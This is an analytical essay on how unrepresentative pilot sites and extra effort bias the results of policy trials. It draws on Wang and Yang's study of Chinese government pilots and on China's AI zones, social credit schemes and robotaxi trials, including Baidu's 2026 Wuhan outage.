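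They recommend repeating trials until the probability that a programme works is at least 95%. Suppose that one candidate programme in ten works, and that 80% of working programmes and 5% of useless ones pass a trial. Of 1,000 candidates, 80 working programmes and 45 useless ones would pass the first trial, so a programme that passed would have a 64% chance of working. In a second, independent trial, 64 of the 80 and about two of the 45 would pass, which raises the chance to about 97%. But repetition protects only against luck, and two trials in the same kind of hospital would share the same site selection bias.

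### When unusual sites do little harm

Some research suggests that site selection bias is less widespread than Opower's experience implies. Wang and Yang report that Gechter and Meager (2021) found limited bias of this kind in experiments with microcredit (small loans to poor households) and conditional cash transfers (payments to families that meet requirements such as school attendance). Two research organisations, the Jameel Poverty Action Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action, had started these experiments.

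The lenders in microcredit trials are unusual. Allcott found that about 2% of the 1,903 microfinance institutions in a global database had taken part in randomised trials, and that these differed from the rest on six of the eight characteristics he compared. For example, they were older and larger. But unusual lenders bias the estimated effect only if the effect depends on the lender. Meager (2015) analysed seven randomised trials in *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* and concluded that the general effect on households was probably positive but small, though it could be negative. The result at one site was also a reasonable guide to the others. The trials averaged about 60% on a scale where 0% means that one site's result gives no information about the others and 100% means that all sites share one effect. Nearly all the variation came from the 27% of households that already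 ran a business. Opower's savings, by contrast, ranged from 0.5% to 2.63%, so the choice of first sites mattered a great deal.

The evidence from American states is weaker than it looks. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) traced 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020 to see which states adopted each one first. Larger and richer states were no more likely to lead. California led most often, but Connecticut was also near the top, while Texas and Florida were in the middle. The share of people living in cities was the only demographic feature that predicted which states led. Since 1990, Republican-leaning states have been more likely to introduce laws that mainly Republican states later adopt, and the same pattern holds among Democratic-leaning states.

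This study measures which states adopt policies first, but the covariance also depends on how well the policies work in each state. DellaVigna and Kim did not observe this for most of the policies, so they can't say whether the leading states got better results than others would have. A state of average wealth may still be unusually urban or have unusually strong support for a law, and either could affect the outcome. The bias may sometimes run the other way. When the federal government offered to pay most of the cost of extending Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, Democratic states accepted first, although a larger share of people in Republican states stood to gain.

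Trials with voluntary participants can still be unrepresentative, as Opower's were, because the suppliers that volunteered were strongly selected. Two other differences seem more important than whether participants volunteer or a central authority picks them. The effect of microcredit varied only moderately between places, and American state officials had less reason than Chinese officials to choose promising sites or spend extra money on them, because no national ministry was judging the states' laws as trials. In Opower's case, the results could be biased without anyone having a motive to distort them, because environmental concern made people respond to the letters and also made their suppliers sign up early. A reader deciding whether to trust a trial can ask why its sites took part and whether the same reason could have affected the result.

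### From benefits to harms

Almost all this research measures benefits such as lower electricity use, better test scores or higher take-up. The formula for site selection bias applies equally well to failure rates, but the direction of the bias depends on whether the feature that got a site into the trial also prevents harm. Skilled staff usually help a site get into a trial and also prevent harm there. In the 1990s, two large trials tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a neck artery. According to Allcott, the organisers admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The operation did well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. A study of ordinary hospital records later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

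Sites that expect trouble may also refuse to take part. *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings* (Ahlin, 2023) analyses the case where an experimenter needs a willing site for a risky treatment and each site has its own forecast of the effect. If those forecasts are reasonably accurate, the sites where the treatment would do most harm will be missing from the trial.

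But a site that gets large benefits can also have more failures. Early adopters may use a tool more often and for harder cases, so a pilot at their sites could overstate the national failure rate. Allcott found that American hospitals that host clinical trials have lower death rates for heart attacks and pneumonia than other hospitals, but higher rates of several complications, perhaps because their patients are sicker. A pilot at such hospitals could make a tool look safe by one measure and dangerous by another.

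A pilot can estimate a programme's benefits with little bias and still misjudge its harms. For example, a scan-reading tool might save doctors about ten minutes a case in every hospital but make ten times as many errors in some hospitals as in others. If errors are rarest in the best hospitals, a pilot run there would estimate the time saved correctly but badly underestimate the errors across all hospitals.

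The research on benefits applies most directly to safeguards, because a safeguard is a programme whose benefit is the harm it prevents. Suppose every hospital in the first example assigns a doctor to check the tool's output. If the doctors catch half the errors, as the extra staff did in the pilot, the national rate falls from 0.73% to about 0.37%. If busy doctors catch one in ten, it falls only to about 0.66%. Kenya's contract teachers give reason to worry about the second outcome, since their contracts also depended on people checking performance and acting on what they found.

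## How does China choose and judge its policy pilots?

China has run enough pilots for researchers to measure how far the choice of sites and extra effort distort the results. Wang and Yang went through 19,812 government documents and identified 633 trials that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. In their 2021 working paper, which contains the detailed figures, they wrote that "more than 80%" of the trials had better-off sites. They kept the same main findings in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, but changed "more than 80%" to "most" in the abstract.

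### From guidelines to national policy

Some trials begin when a local government tries an idea on its own. If the idea looks promising, it usually reaches the central government within a year or two. A ministry then publishes guidelines for a formal trial. If the policy involves more than one department, other ministries or the State Council, China's cabinet, may also sign the guidelines.

The ministry then assigns the trial sites or lets localities volunteer. It assigned the sites in 324 of the 594 trials of policies intended for the whole country, and in the other 270 at least some localities could volunteer. Those that volunteer may be under pressure to do so. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, which draws on more than 3,000 local regulations and fieldwork in the cities of Foshan and Ganzhou, describes local officials who now risk punishment if they don't experiment.

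The average trial lasted a little over two years and had about 19 sites, though about a quarter of trials had only one. A successful trial ends with a central document that extends the policy to the whole country. Wang and Yang counted a completed trial as a failure if no such document followed.

China tested carbon trading from 2011 to 2021 in five cities (Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chongqing) and two provinces (Guangdong and Hubei), then took the policy national without a second wave of sites. A reform that made it easier to start a company by separating permits from business licences went through three waves and 24 cities between 2015 and 2018 before the government extended it. Fourteen provinces tried insuring farmers against natural disasters from 2017, but the trial stopped after two waves and the government did not extend it.

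About 54% of completed trials led to a national policy. The figure is 53.9% in the working paper's text and 54.5% in a table that covers only completed trials of policies meant for the whole country. The table's figure for all 633 trials is 44.7%, but that includes about 100 that were still running and a few dozen that tested policies for a single region.

Ministries started fewer than ten policy trials a year in the 1980s and 1990s. The annual number peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. Part of the fall came from ministries taking direct control of their local offices. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a wider turn towards central control after 2013.

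### The case for experimentation under hierarchy

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann gave the system its best-known name, "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials try out policies, while central leaders set the goals, protect the officials who take risks and decide which results to spread. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann 2008) applies the idea to the reform of state-owned enterprises. From 1978 to the mid-1990s, repeated trials changed managers' incentives and the legal form of companies but left the companies' privileges intact. Heilmann accepts that the trials wasted resources, but they also got managers and officials used to new practices and weakened the opposition to reform. When the Asian financial crisis and China's negotiations to join the World Trade Organization forced the leadership to act, it could draw on years of trials.

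Going from a local pilot to a national law could take decades. Shenyang let a factory go bankrupt in 1986, the first bankruptcy in the People's Republic, but a modern bankruptcy law for companies in general did not take effect until 2007.

Heilmann also thinks that the government learned from pilots that went badly. In the 1980s, officials already knew that they would have to reform enterprises, bureaucracies and welfare together, because the enterprises provided much of the welfare. They started small trials of combined reforms, which soon got stuck. *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (Heilmann 2009) argues that these apparent failures helped policy makers discover the costs and risks of state-sector reform. This is close to a safety lesson, because they learned something new before the national reform. Heilmann contrasts China's experience with that of the Soviet Union under Brezhnev,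 where economic reform stalled.

The evidence for this account is historical. Heilmann concedes that nobody can observe policy learning while it happens, so researchers infer it afterwards from changes in debate and policy. He also warns against generalising across fields, because he finds that Chinese officials learned a great deal about foreign trade and very little about fighting corruption.

Heilmann's account depends on central leaders being able to tell which lessons from a pilot apply elsewhere. To do so, they have to judge whether the pilot succeeded because of the policy or because of a rich site, a lucky year or an unusually ambitious mayor. His case studies show that leaders sometimes managed this, but can't show how often they failed.

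### Testing whether the sites were typical

China's National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates national policy, instructs ministries that trial sites "should be fairly representative" because the trials are meant to provide lessons for the whole country.

To check whether ministries followed this instruction, Wang and Yang compared income per head (strictly, GDP per person) in the places that joined each trial with income in the places that did not, using figures for the year before the trial. For each trial they calculated

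t = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are average incomes in the trial sites and the other places, s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of places. The top of the fraction is the income gap, and the bottom is the gap that chance alone would typically produce. A large positive t means the trial sites were richer than random selection would explain.

Suppose ten cities join a trial and 90 do not. The ten have an average income of 50,000 yuan with a standard deviation of 20,000, while the others have an average of 40,000 with a standard deviation of 15,000. The t-statistic for the difference is about 1.5. With so few trial cities, it would have to exceed about 1.8 to reject the hypothesis of representative selection at the 10% level. The trial would therefore pass this test even though its cities were 25% richer on average than the rest.

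The sites were richer in 80.7% of trials, compared with about half if ministries had picked them by lottery. The test rejected random selection in 50.5% of trials, compared with about 10% under a lottery. The pattern was similar when Wang and Yang compared population, total output or government revenue, and it held when they left out centrally administered cities such as Beijing and Shanghai. Agricultural trials tended to go to places that already had higher farm output, and tax trials to places that already collected more tax.

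Pilot sites were much less typical in some fields than in others. In the table, "representative" means only that the test did not reject the hypothesis that the sites were typical.

| National policy trials | Number | Average t | Share with representative sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 594 | 2.70 | 48% |
| Finance | 53 | 5.27 | 36% |
| Industry and information technology | 27 | 4.00 | 40% |
| Market supervision | 77 | 3.22 | 33% |
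| Population and health | 35 | 2.07 | 41% |
| Transport | 20 | 0.93 | 84% |
| Run by provinces | 198 | 1.11 | 72% |
| Run by cities | 260 | 4.30 | 29% |
| Run by counties | 136 | 1.55 | 57% |

Some of these differences come from the statistical test. A trial run by provinces had about five sites on average, and with so few it is hard to show that they were unrepresentative. The figures for cities and counties probably understate how unrepresentative the sites were, because Wang and Yang compared each site only with other cities or counties in the same province. If a ministry chose a rich province and the province then chose average counties, the trial would still look representative.

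### Who gets a trial

One reason for the pattern is that a successful trial helps an official's career. Wang and Yang found that local politicians who took part in successful trials were 22.3% more likely to win promotion, whereas taking part in a failed trial made no such difference. They also found that a city joined more trials in years when its leader had better promotion prospects, which they estimated from age, rank and time in the job. The increase came almost entirely from trials run by ministries whose local offices answer to the local government, where a local leader can influence the trial and take credit for it.

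When a new minister took office, the provinces where he or she had once worked received 28.8% more of the ministry's trials. The increase came from trials in which the ministry assigned the sites, which suggests that the minister chose former colleagues rather than waiting for them to volunteer. This could be favouritism, but a minister may also trust people they know to carry out a difficult policy properly.

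Cities that had seen more protests in the previous year were also less likely to host a trial, though each extra protest made only a small difference. The effect was much stronger when the ministry assigned the sites, so Beijing's nervousness about unrest seems to explain the pattern better than reluctance in the cities.

The evidence on careers and connections is statistically weak. In the strictest versions of both tests, an effect as large as the one Wang and Yang found would appear by chance nearly one time in ten if there were no effect. Still, trials that let localities volunteer were less representative than those with assigned sites (36% passed the representativeness test, against 61%), as one would expect if ambitious local leaders sought trials out. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias towards richer sites to political motives of this kind.

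### Extra money while Beijing is watching

Something other than the trials might have caused the rise of about 5% in spending while they ran. Counties that join trials might be growing faster, or the whole country might be spending more on schools or roads that year. To rule this out, Wang and Yang sorted county budgets into six fields, such as infrastructure and agriculture. They then compared spending in the trial's field with the same county's spending in other fields, and with spending in the same field in counties outside the trial. A boom in one county would raise its spending in every field, and a national push on schools would raise education spending everywhere, so neither could produce the result.

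Each additional trial raised its field's share of the county budget by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, from an average of 17.4%. The increase was larger where the local leader had better promotion prospects. When policies were rolled out nationally, spending did not clearly rise, even where leaders had good prospects.

An extra 5% is not much money, but a county government can also give a trial its best staff or its mayor's attention, which the budget would not record. Wang and Yang found another sign of effort in the local plans. Leaders with better prospects issued plans whose wording differed more from those of earlier sites in the same trial, presumably to stand out. Heilmann would see some value in this, because variety is how a government discovers new solutions. But variety also makes a success harder to copy, since the ministry has to work out which part of the local version caused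 it.

### Does the central government allow for this?

A biased trial does little damage if the people reading the results correct for the bias. A minister who knows that a policy did well in Shanghai with the help of extra money can expect less from it in Gansu, one of the poorest provinces. To find out whether ministers make this correction, Wang and Yang looked for events that would improve a site's results without making the policy any better.

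One such event was a windfall from land. Chinese counties earn large sums by converting farmland for building. They earn more when low interest rates encourage developers to borrow, and counties with suitably flat land benefit most. Neither the slope of the land nor the national interest rate affects whether, say, a new licensing system works, so Wang and Yang combined the two to isolate the part of each county's land income that was due to luck. They estimate that when land income doubled at a trial site, the policy being tested there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. If ministers had discounted luck, the windfalls would have had no effect. Wang and Yang measured income in logarithms, so if these were the usual natural logarithms, the effect of a doubling would be nearer two points.

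Changes of leadership during a trial had a larger effect. When a city's new party secretary had promotion prospects one standard deviation better than their predecessor's, the policy's chance of going national rose by 7.1 percentage points. Changes of leadership before the trial had no such effect.

Wang and Yang conclude that the central government mistakes luck and hard work at the pilot sites for merit in the policy. Alternatively, a rich county or an ambitious secretary may lobby harder for the policy. In either case, the decision to take a policy national depends partly on something that most other counties will not have. Policies in completed trials had roughly an even chance of going national, so an effect of a few percentage points either way would change the outcome in only a small minority of cases.

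Trials with less typical sites were also more likely to lead to national policies, especially when the government had not committed itself in advance. Wang and Yang call this result only suggestive. A policy might go national because rich sites made it look better than it was, or ministries might send their most promising policies to rich sites.

On average, a policy's effect on economic growth was 74% smaller in places that adopted it at national roll-out than at the trial sites. When Wang and Yang accounted for the choice of sites and the leaders' career prospects, the effect was 85% smaller. Places that resembled the trial sites did better. For every standard deviation by which a county differed from them in income and public finances, its growth after roll-out was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points lower, compared with average growth of about 8%.

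Rich sites and extra effort don't account for all of the 74%. The calculation covers only policies that went national, so the winner's curse would probably have caused some decline even if the ministries had chosen every site at random.

### A reform that helped rich counties and hurt poor ones

The best illustration is a trial that never became national policy. Chinese counties normally answer to a city-level government (a prefecture), which answers to the province. To help county economies grow, the central government began in the early 2000s to let provinces deal with some counties directly, which gave those counties more control over their money. The trial ended in 2015, after reaching 1,246 counties in more than ten waves.

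The early sites were far richer than other counties, with a t-statistic as high as 9.1 in the first two years. The government then moved on to poorer places, and by 2007 new sites were clearly poorer than the rest, with a t-statistic of −6.2. Towards the end, new sites were closer to typical.

Wang and Yang found that the reform raised growth in richer counties and lowered it in poorer ones. They estimated that if the government had extended it to every county, the gains and losses would have cancelled out. An evaluation based on the first two years would have shown mostly the gains.

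This case supports both Heilmann and his critics. The later waves reached the places where the reform did harm, and the government did not extend the reform nationally, although Wang and Yang don't establish that the losses were the reason. But by then the trial had covered over 40% of China's county-level units, and the poor counties among them had suffered the damage that a pilot is supposed to prevent.

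A few poor counties joined in the early waves, and their growth suffered about as much as that of the poor counties that joined later. If officials had separated the early results by income instead of looking at the average, they might have noticed the losses years earlier. But with so few poor counties at that stage, they could easily have attributed the losses to chance.

Wang and Yang describe all seven carbon trading pilot sites as among the most developed places in China, although Chongqing and Hubei had only about average incomes in 2011. No later wave of pilots tested carbon trading in poorer provinces, where a weaker administration might have struggled to check what factories and power stations were emitting.

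### Three defences of the system

Rich places may be the right sites for difficult trials, since a ministry can't easily blame a failure there on weak officials. Wang and Yang reply that trials involving a single ministry, which are presumably simpler, had slightly less typical sites than trials involving several, with average t-statistics of 2.84 and 2.65. However, the table in their working paper reverses these two numbers, and only the table's order is consistent with the overall average of 2.70. The more complex trials therefore had the less typical sites, as we would expect if rich places were chosen for difficult trials. But the difference is small, and complex trials also had more sites, which tends to raise the t-statistic.

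Wang and Yang's simulations are a better reply. They modelled a government that wants to learn a policy's true effect, persuade sceptics and get the best result it can from the trial itself. Even a government that cared only about the trial's result would seldom favour rich sites by much. Fewer than 5% of the best designs had a t-statistic above 1, and none exceeded 2.6, whereas the actual average was 2.7. Wang and Yang then let richer counties provide better information or carry out the policy better, and let counties stay out if the policy would not help them. Both changes made richer sites somewhat more common, but still much less common than in reality. The result depends on the model, so there may still be a good reason to favour rich sites, but for administrative skill to be that reason, it would have to matter much more than they assumed.

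A ministry might also start in well-run places so that mistakes do less harm, and the county reform followed this pattern. That is a sensible reason to choose those places first, but it can't justify expanding the policy nationwide based on the first wave alone.

Another defence is that the government does reject policies. About 46% of completed trials led to no national policy, even though central officials had thought each idea promising enough to test. The true proportion of rejected ideas is higher, because Wang and Yang's data leave out local experiments that the central government never took up. In 190 trials, the government had published a timetable for national roll-out before the trial began. More than a third of those policies had still not gone national by the end of the study, though some of the trials were still running.

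So ministries do not approve every policy they try. But a high rejection rate is good evidence of learning only if they reject the right policies, which is hard to check because few ministries record why a trial ended. A policy may disappear because it harmed people, cost too much or lost its sponsor to retirement. Approval does not always follow from learning either, because a trial can help a government by changing public attitudes, whatever it reveals about the policy. Zhu and Wang (2024), in *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public*, compared national surveys from before and after a pension trial and found that the trial had made citizens more willing to accept responsibility for their own welfare.

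A biased pilot may still be better than none. Wang and Yang state that they did not compare China's system with one in which the government introduces policies everywhere at once, so their results don't show whether the country gained from its trials. The county reform suggests that it sometimes did, since an immediate national launch would have hurt every poor county instead of some of them. According to Heilmann, there might have been no reform at all without trials. Wang and Yang argue only that the government could have learned more from the same number of trials if it had spread them more evenly and discounted the results from its best sites.

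### What growth figures leave out

Wang and Yang judged policies by their effect on local economic growth, which allowed them to compare trials in fields as different as education and finance. A failure affects that measure only if it slows a county's economy. A change to hospital rules could harm several hundred patients without noticeably affecting the growth figures, and a lax pollution rule might even improve them. The 74% fall therefore can't be converted into a rise in accidents or errors.

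The political motives are easier to apply to safety. An official who gains from a successful trial and gets nothing for a failed one has little reason to report a fault, although Wang and Yang did not measure whether officials hid faults. If ministries keep trials away from cities with recent protests, they are less likely to find out which policies cause anger or disorder where people already distrust the authorities. A government that credits a policy for results that came from a site's good luck will probably also credit it for a safety record that came from the site's skilled inspectors.

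Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, found that trials worked well in sectors where political elites could profit from new kinds of business, but "largely failed" to improve the provision of social goods. That would have needed active supervision by society and strict enforcement by the central government. Safety needs much the same things, because the people harmed are often not the people running the trial, and somebody has to hear their complaints and act on them.

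Carbon trading, for example, relies on companies reporting their emissions truthfully. In March 2022, eight months after trading began on the national market, the environment ministry publicly accused four consulting and testing firms of falsifying or mishandling emissions data. An inspector could have found that weakness by retesting coal samples at a few power stations, but not from growth figures for the seven trial sites.

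## What have China's AI and digital pilots revealed?

The best-documented failures in China's digital pilots come from local social credit schemes and driverless taxis. Some local governments penalised residents for conduct that had little to do with creditworthiness. Newspapers criticised this practice in one county in 2010, but central officials restricted such penalties only after the pilots had spread to dozens of cities. In Wuhan, more than 100 driverless taxis stopped in traffic on a single evening. By then Baidu, which runs them, had expanded the service well beyond the city. Much less is public about what went wrong in the AI pilot zones, the AI social experiment bases and the central bank's fintech pilot.

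### AI zones in the strongest cities

In 2019 China's Ministry of Science and Technology invited cities to apply to become "innovation and development pilot zones" for AI. Its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) called for about 20 zones by 2023, and 11 existed by March 2020. The ministry wanted cities that already had top universities, national laboratories and leading technology companies. The revised *Guidelines* (2020) described the zones as areas for technology demonstrations, policy tests and social experiments. The priorities were to solve research problems, bring AI to market and "accumulate experience that can be replicated and scaled".

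The first 11 zones were ten cities and Deqing, a county in Zhejiang province. The table compares the cities' GDP per person with the national figure for 2018, the year before the programme began. The figures are rounded from those that statistics offices first published.

| Place | GDP per person, 2018 (yuan) | Multiple of the national figure |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 190,000 | 2.9 |
| Beijing | 140,000 | 2.2 |
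| Hangzhou | 140,000 | 2.2 |
| Shanghai | 135,000 | 2.1 |
| Tianjin | 121,000 | 1.9 |
| Jinan | 106,000 | 1.6 |
| Hefei | 97,000 | 1.5 |
| Chengdu | 95,000 | 1.5 |
| Xi'an | 85,000 | 1.3 |
| Chongqing | 66,000 | 1.0 |
| China | 65,000 | 1.0 |

The ten cities average about 1.8 times the national figure. Statisticians later cut Tianjin's output by more than a quarter, but the city remains above the national figure. The gap fits the positive selection that Wang and Yang found in most of China's policy trials, but this test is cruder than theirs because they compared trial cities with other cities. The national figure includes villages and small towns, so almost any list of large cities would exceed it. It is plausible that AI systems fail less often in rich places, since a hospital in Shenzhen can hire engineers more easily than one in rural Gansu, but the table's income figures cannot establish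 this.

It is hard to trace any national rule to a fault found in a pilot zone. Shanghai and Shenzhen passed their own AI regulations in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. The national rules on generative AI followed in 2023 and covered chatbots of a kind that barely existed when the first zones opened. No evaluation of failures in the zones appears to be public.

### Social experiments and financial tests

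The purpose of the AI social experiment bases is much closer to finding safety lessons. In September 2021, the Cyberspace Administration and seven other central bodies named 92 bases, most devoted to a single field such as schools, elderly care or urban management. Researchers there are meant to follow communities over long periods as AI is introduced and record its social effects.

The sites are also more varied. Pingding, a county in the coal-mining province of Shanxi, was among the first ten bases for urban management. According to China Daily's *Pingding founds national smart social governance experimental base* (2022), it was the only county-level base in the country, and its plans included gathering and sharing more data. A county like this could reveal problems that Shenzhen would not. But no evaluation of what the bases found appears to be public, so officials elsewhere can't easily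 learn from them.

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, started its fintech pilot in Beijing in December 2019 and extended it to Shanghai, Shenzhen and other cities in 2020. The pilot was built around licensed financial institutions, with technology companies as partners, whereas the UK's sandbox admitted start-ups on their own. Each applicant published a declaration covering the product's legality, security, risk controls and complaints procedure. The public could comment before the test began, which gave outsiders a way to point out weaknesses.

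In October 2020 the central bank issued three technical standards for the pilot, on testing, security and risk monitoring. The first six products had entered the pilot only that January, so the standards were probably based more on planning than on finished tests. There is far more public information about what firms intended to test than about the faults they found.

The largest fintech dispute of the period arose outside the pilot. Ant Group, which owns the payment app Alipay, was already arranging loans for hundreds of millions of people when regulators stopped its share sale in November 2020 and proposed stricter rules for online lending. A pilot for new products could not have revealed a danger in a service that was already that large.

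The absence of published failures is weak evidence of safety if a programme's operators would probably not have disclosed a fault. If half of all pilots had a serious fault and operators disclosed only one in five of those faults, a pilot with no disclosed fault would still have a 44% chance of having a serious fault. If operators disclosed nine in ten, the chance would be about 9%. The zones, bases and fintech tests may have gone well, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

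### How Beijing restricted social credit

Social credit is a loose name for government records of whether people and companies meet their legal and financial obligations. The national system relies mainly on blacklists, such as the courts' list of people who refuse to pay debts they can afford. Points for residents were a local experiment, and China has never had a single national score for every citizen, though foreign reports often described one.

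Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, began one of the earliest social credit schemes in 2010. Residents started with 1,000 points and received a grade from A to D. They could lose points for drunk driving or unpaid loans, but also for petitioning the authorities in ways officials considered disruptive. Chinese newspapers compared the grades with the "good citizen" certificates that Japanese occupiers had issued during the war. The criticism came four years before the State Council published its national social credit plan, so central officials had an early warning.

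The National Development and Reform Commission and the central bank approved 43 social credit pilot cities in 2015 and 2016. In January 2018 they named the first 12 demonstration cities, 11 of them in coastal provinces. Cities competed largely on how much credit information they collected and how widely they used it. A city could therefore improve its standing by extending the scheme to more areas of life, which is what critics objected to.

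By 2019 several local governments had added jaywalking, fare-dodging and failure to sort rubbish to the conduct that could damage a person's credit record. Lawyers and commentators in the state media complained that officials were imposing penalties without a legal basis and calling everything a matter of credit. In September 2020 Suzhou, one of the 12 demonstration cities, tried out a "civility code", a phone app that would score residents' behaviour. It provoked so much anger online that the city withdrew it within days.

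The central government tightened the rules in stages. In July 2019 the Commission said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. In December 2020 the State Council's General Office told local governments that any penalty reducing a person's rights must have a basis in law or regulations and be proportionate to the misconduct. A year later the Commission and the central bank published national lists of the information that authorities could collect and the penalties they could impose.

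This is the clearest case of a lesson from a Chinese digital pilot reaching national rules. Local trials exposed officials using a credit scheme to punish whatever conduct they disliked, and central officials then restricted the practice. The trials may also have helped prevent a national scoring system, although the 2014 plan never included one.

The order of events suggests that public criticism did more than official evaluation to expose the problem. Newspapers identified it from one county in 2010, yet central reviewers later honoured cities that were scoring their residents. Suzhou received its award before it introduced its civility code, so the reviewers can't be blamed for missing that scheme. Ministries may have raised the same concerns in internal reviews, but if so, they still took a decade to act on them.

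### Driverless cars on selected roads

China's driverless-car pilots grew through local permits. Beijing started in 2020 in Yizhuang, a development zone on the edge of the city. In August 2022 Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu, began carrying passengers in driverless cars in Wuhan, which became the company's largest fully driverless area at about 3,000 square kilometres. By the end of 2025 Shanghai had opened roads covering about a third of its area to pilots, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026), but had left out some roads in Lujiazui, the crowded financial district.

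A separate national pilot for carmakers covered conditional automation, in which the car drives itself under set conditions but a person must take over when asked, as well as cars that need no such help. In the draft notice for that pilot, 工业和信息化部's *关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知（征求意见稿）*, the industry ministry proposed to select cars ready for mass production and cities with suitable infrastructure and safety management, and planned to use the experience to write laws and technical standards. The final guide, 工业和信息化部's *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, required manufacturers to have full-time safety and cybersecurity teams, and one of its four parts covered suspending or leaving a trial.

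China issued its first two permits for conditional automation in December 2025. One allowed a Changan car to drive itself in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres an hour, and the other allowed an Arcfox car to do so on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80. These limits make sense for a first step, but a good record within them would reveal little about how the cars would handle rural roads or heavy rain at full speed.

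Officials and companies mostly publicised how much they had tested. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses* gives the industry ministry's totals, including 57,000 kilometres of open roads and more than 220 million kilometres of tests. 王 (2026) recalls in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that until 2023 Baidu most often quoted its test mileage, the number of cities that had licensed it and how often a human had to take over. Of these three measures, only the frequency of human takeovers is much help in judging safety.

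上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划* (2026) sets Shanghai's headline targets for 2027, including 6 million passenger trips, 800,000 shipping containers and 5,000 kilometres of open roads. By the city's own count, it had already opened 5,239 kilometres a week before it issued the plan. Its annual review, 上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范推进工作小组's *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025 年度）* (2026), also opens by emphasising national firsts. Shanghai's promise to lead the country makes it harder for the city to decide how to respond when its cars start to fail.

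### Accidents during expansion

The deadliest accident of 2025 involved driver assistance, which helps with steering and speed but leaves the driver responsible. In March three students died when a Xiaomi car crashed on a motorway in Anhui shortly after its assistance system handed control back to the driver. In April the industry ministry called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and told them to test such systems fully and stop exaggerating what the systems could do, Cailian Press reported in *MIIT* (2025).

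Combined driver-assistance systems were in 70% of new passenger cars in China by 2026, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*, but the mandatory safety standard for them takes effect only in January 2027. China's market regulator also runs a sandbox in which carmakers look for unknown hazards. Tests can last up to two years and begin only after a model has received its production permit, so cars with these hazards may already be on the road.

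Driverless taxis had accidents too. A Baidu Apollo Go car with a passenger inside fell into a construction pit in Chongqing in August 2025, and in December a robotaxi run by Hello, a bike-sharing company, hit pedestrians in Zhuzhou. News of both accidents spread through bystanders' videos. The AI Incident Database's entity page for Baidu also lists an earlier alleged collision with a pedestrian.

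The largest failure came on the evening of 31 March 2026, when Apollo Go cars, about 100 by most reports, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a system fault and reported no injuries, but 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a news portal, mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. It attributes the outage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which made the cars stop where they were as a precaution. If so, a safeguard caused the danger, but officials haven't confirmed this explanation.

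Passengers' accounts suggest that the helpline was a second weak safeguard. One passenger said the car's emergency button repeatedly cut him off and he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), got through in about ten seconds, opened the door and left. Both accounts would make sense if the helpline could handle a few calls but not a hundred.

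A short trial would probably have missed the outage, which came about 1,300 days after the driverless service started in Wuhan. If such a fault occurs on one day in 1,300, a three-month trial has about a 7% chance of including it, however many cars take part. Even if the outage had happened during a trial with only five cars, the helpline would have coped. Baidu could have tested the response more cheaply by deliberately stopping part of the fleet on closed roads and having every passenger call for help at once.

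A similar failure had occurred three months earlier, when a power cut left Waymo's robotaxis stranded in San Francisco. The Wuhan outage came before the national safety standard for driverless cars took effect, so the service was still legally a trial, although it had long since expanded. Apollo Go was operating hundreds of cars in more than a dozen cities and completed 3.2 million rides in the first quarter of 2026.

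### The official response

Two weeks after the outage, three ministries told local authorities to inspect their own vehicle trials, correct any problems and improve their emergency response, as CGTN (2026) reported. Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) links the order directly to Wuhan. Local officials can inspect their own projects quickly because they know them, but many had also spent years promoting them.

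Regulators also stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), so companies could not add cars, begin new tests or enter new cities. It was at least the second such pause. The previous one, in late 2024, followed protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs. Public anger can evidently halt expansion in China even if no one has found a technical fault.

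The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that the industry-wide review ended in late June and that some cities began issuing permits again in July. Neither the government nor Baidu had explained the cause by then. A Wuhan transport official had said on 2 April that the city would publish its findings, but FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or how it had fixed the problem. Chinese regulators may know both, but other companies and foreign regulators, who could have checked their own systems for the same weakness, have had to rely on rumours.

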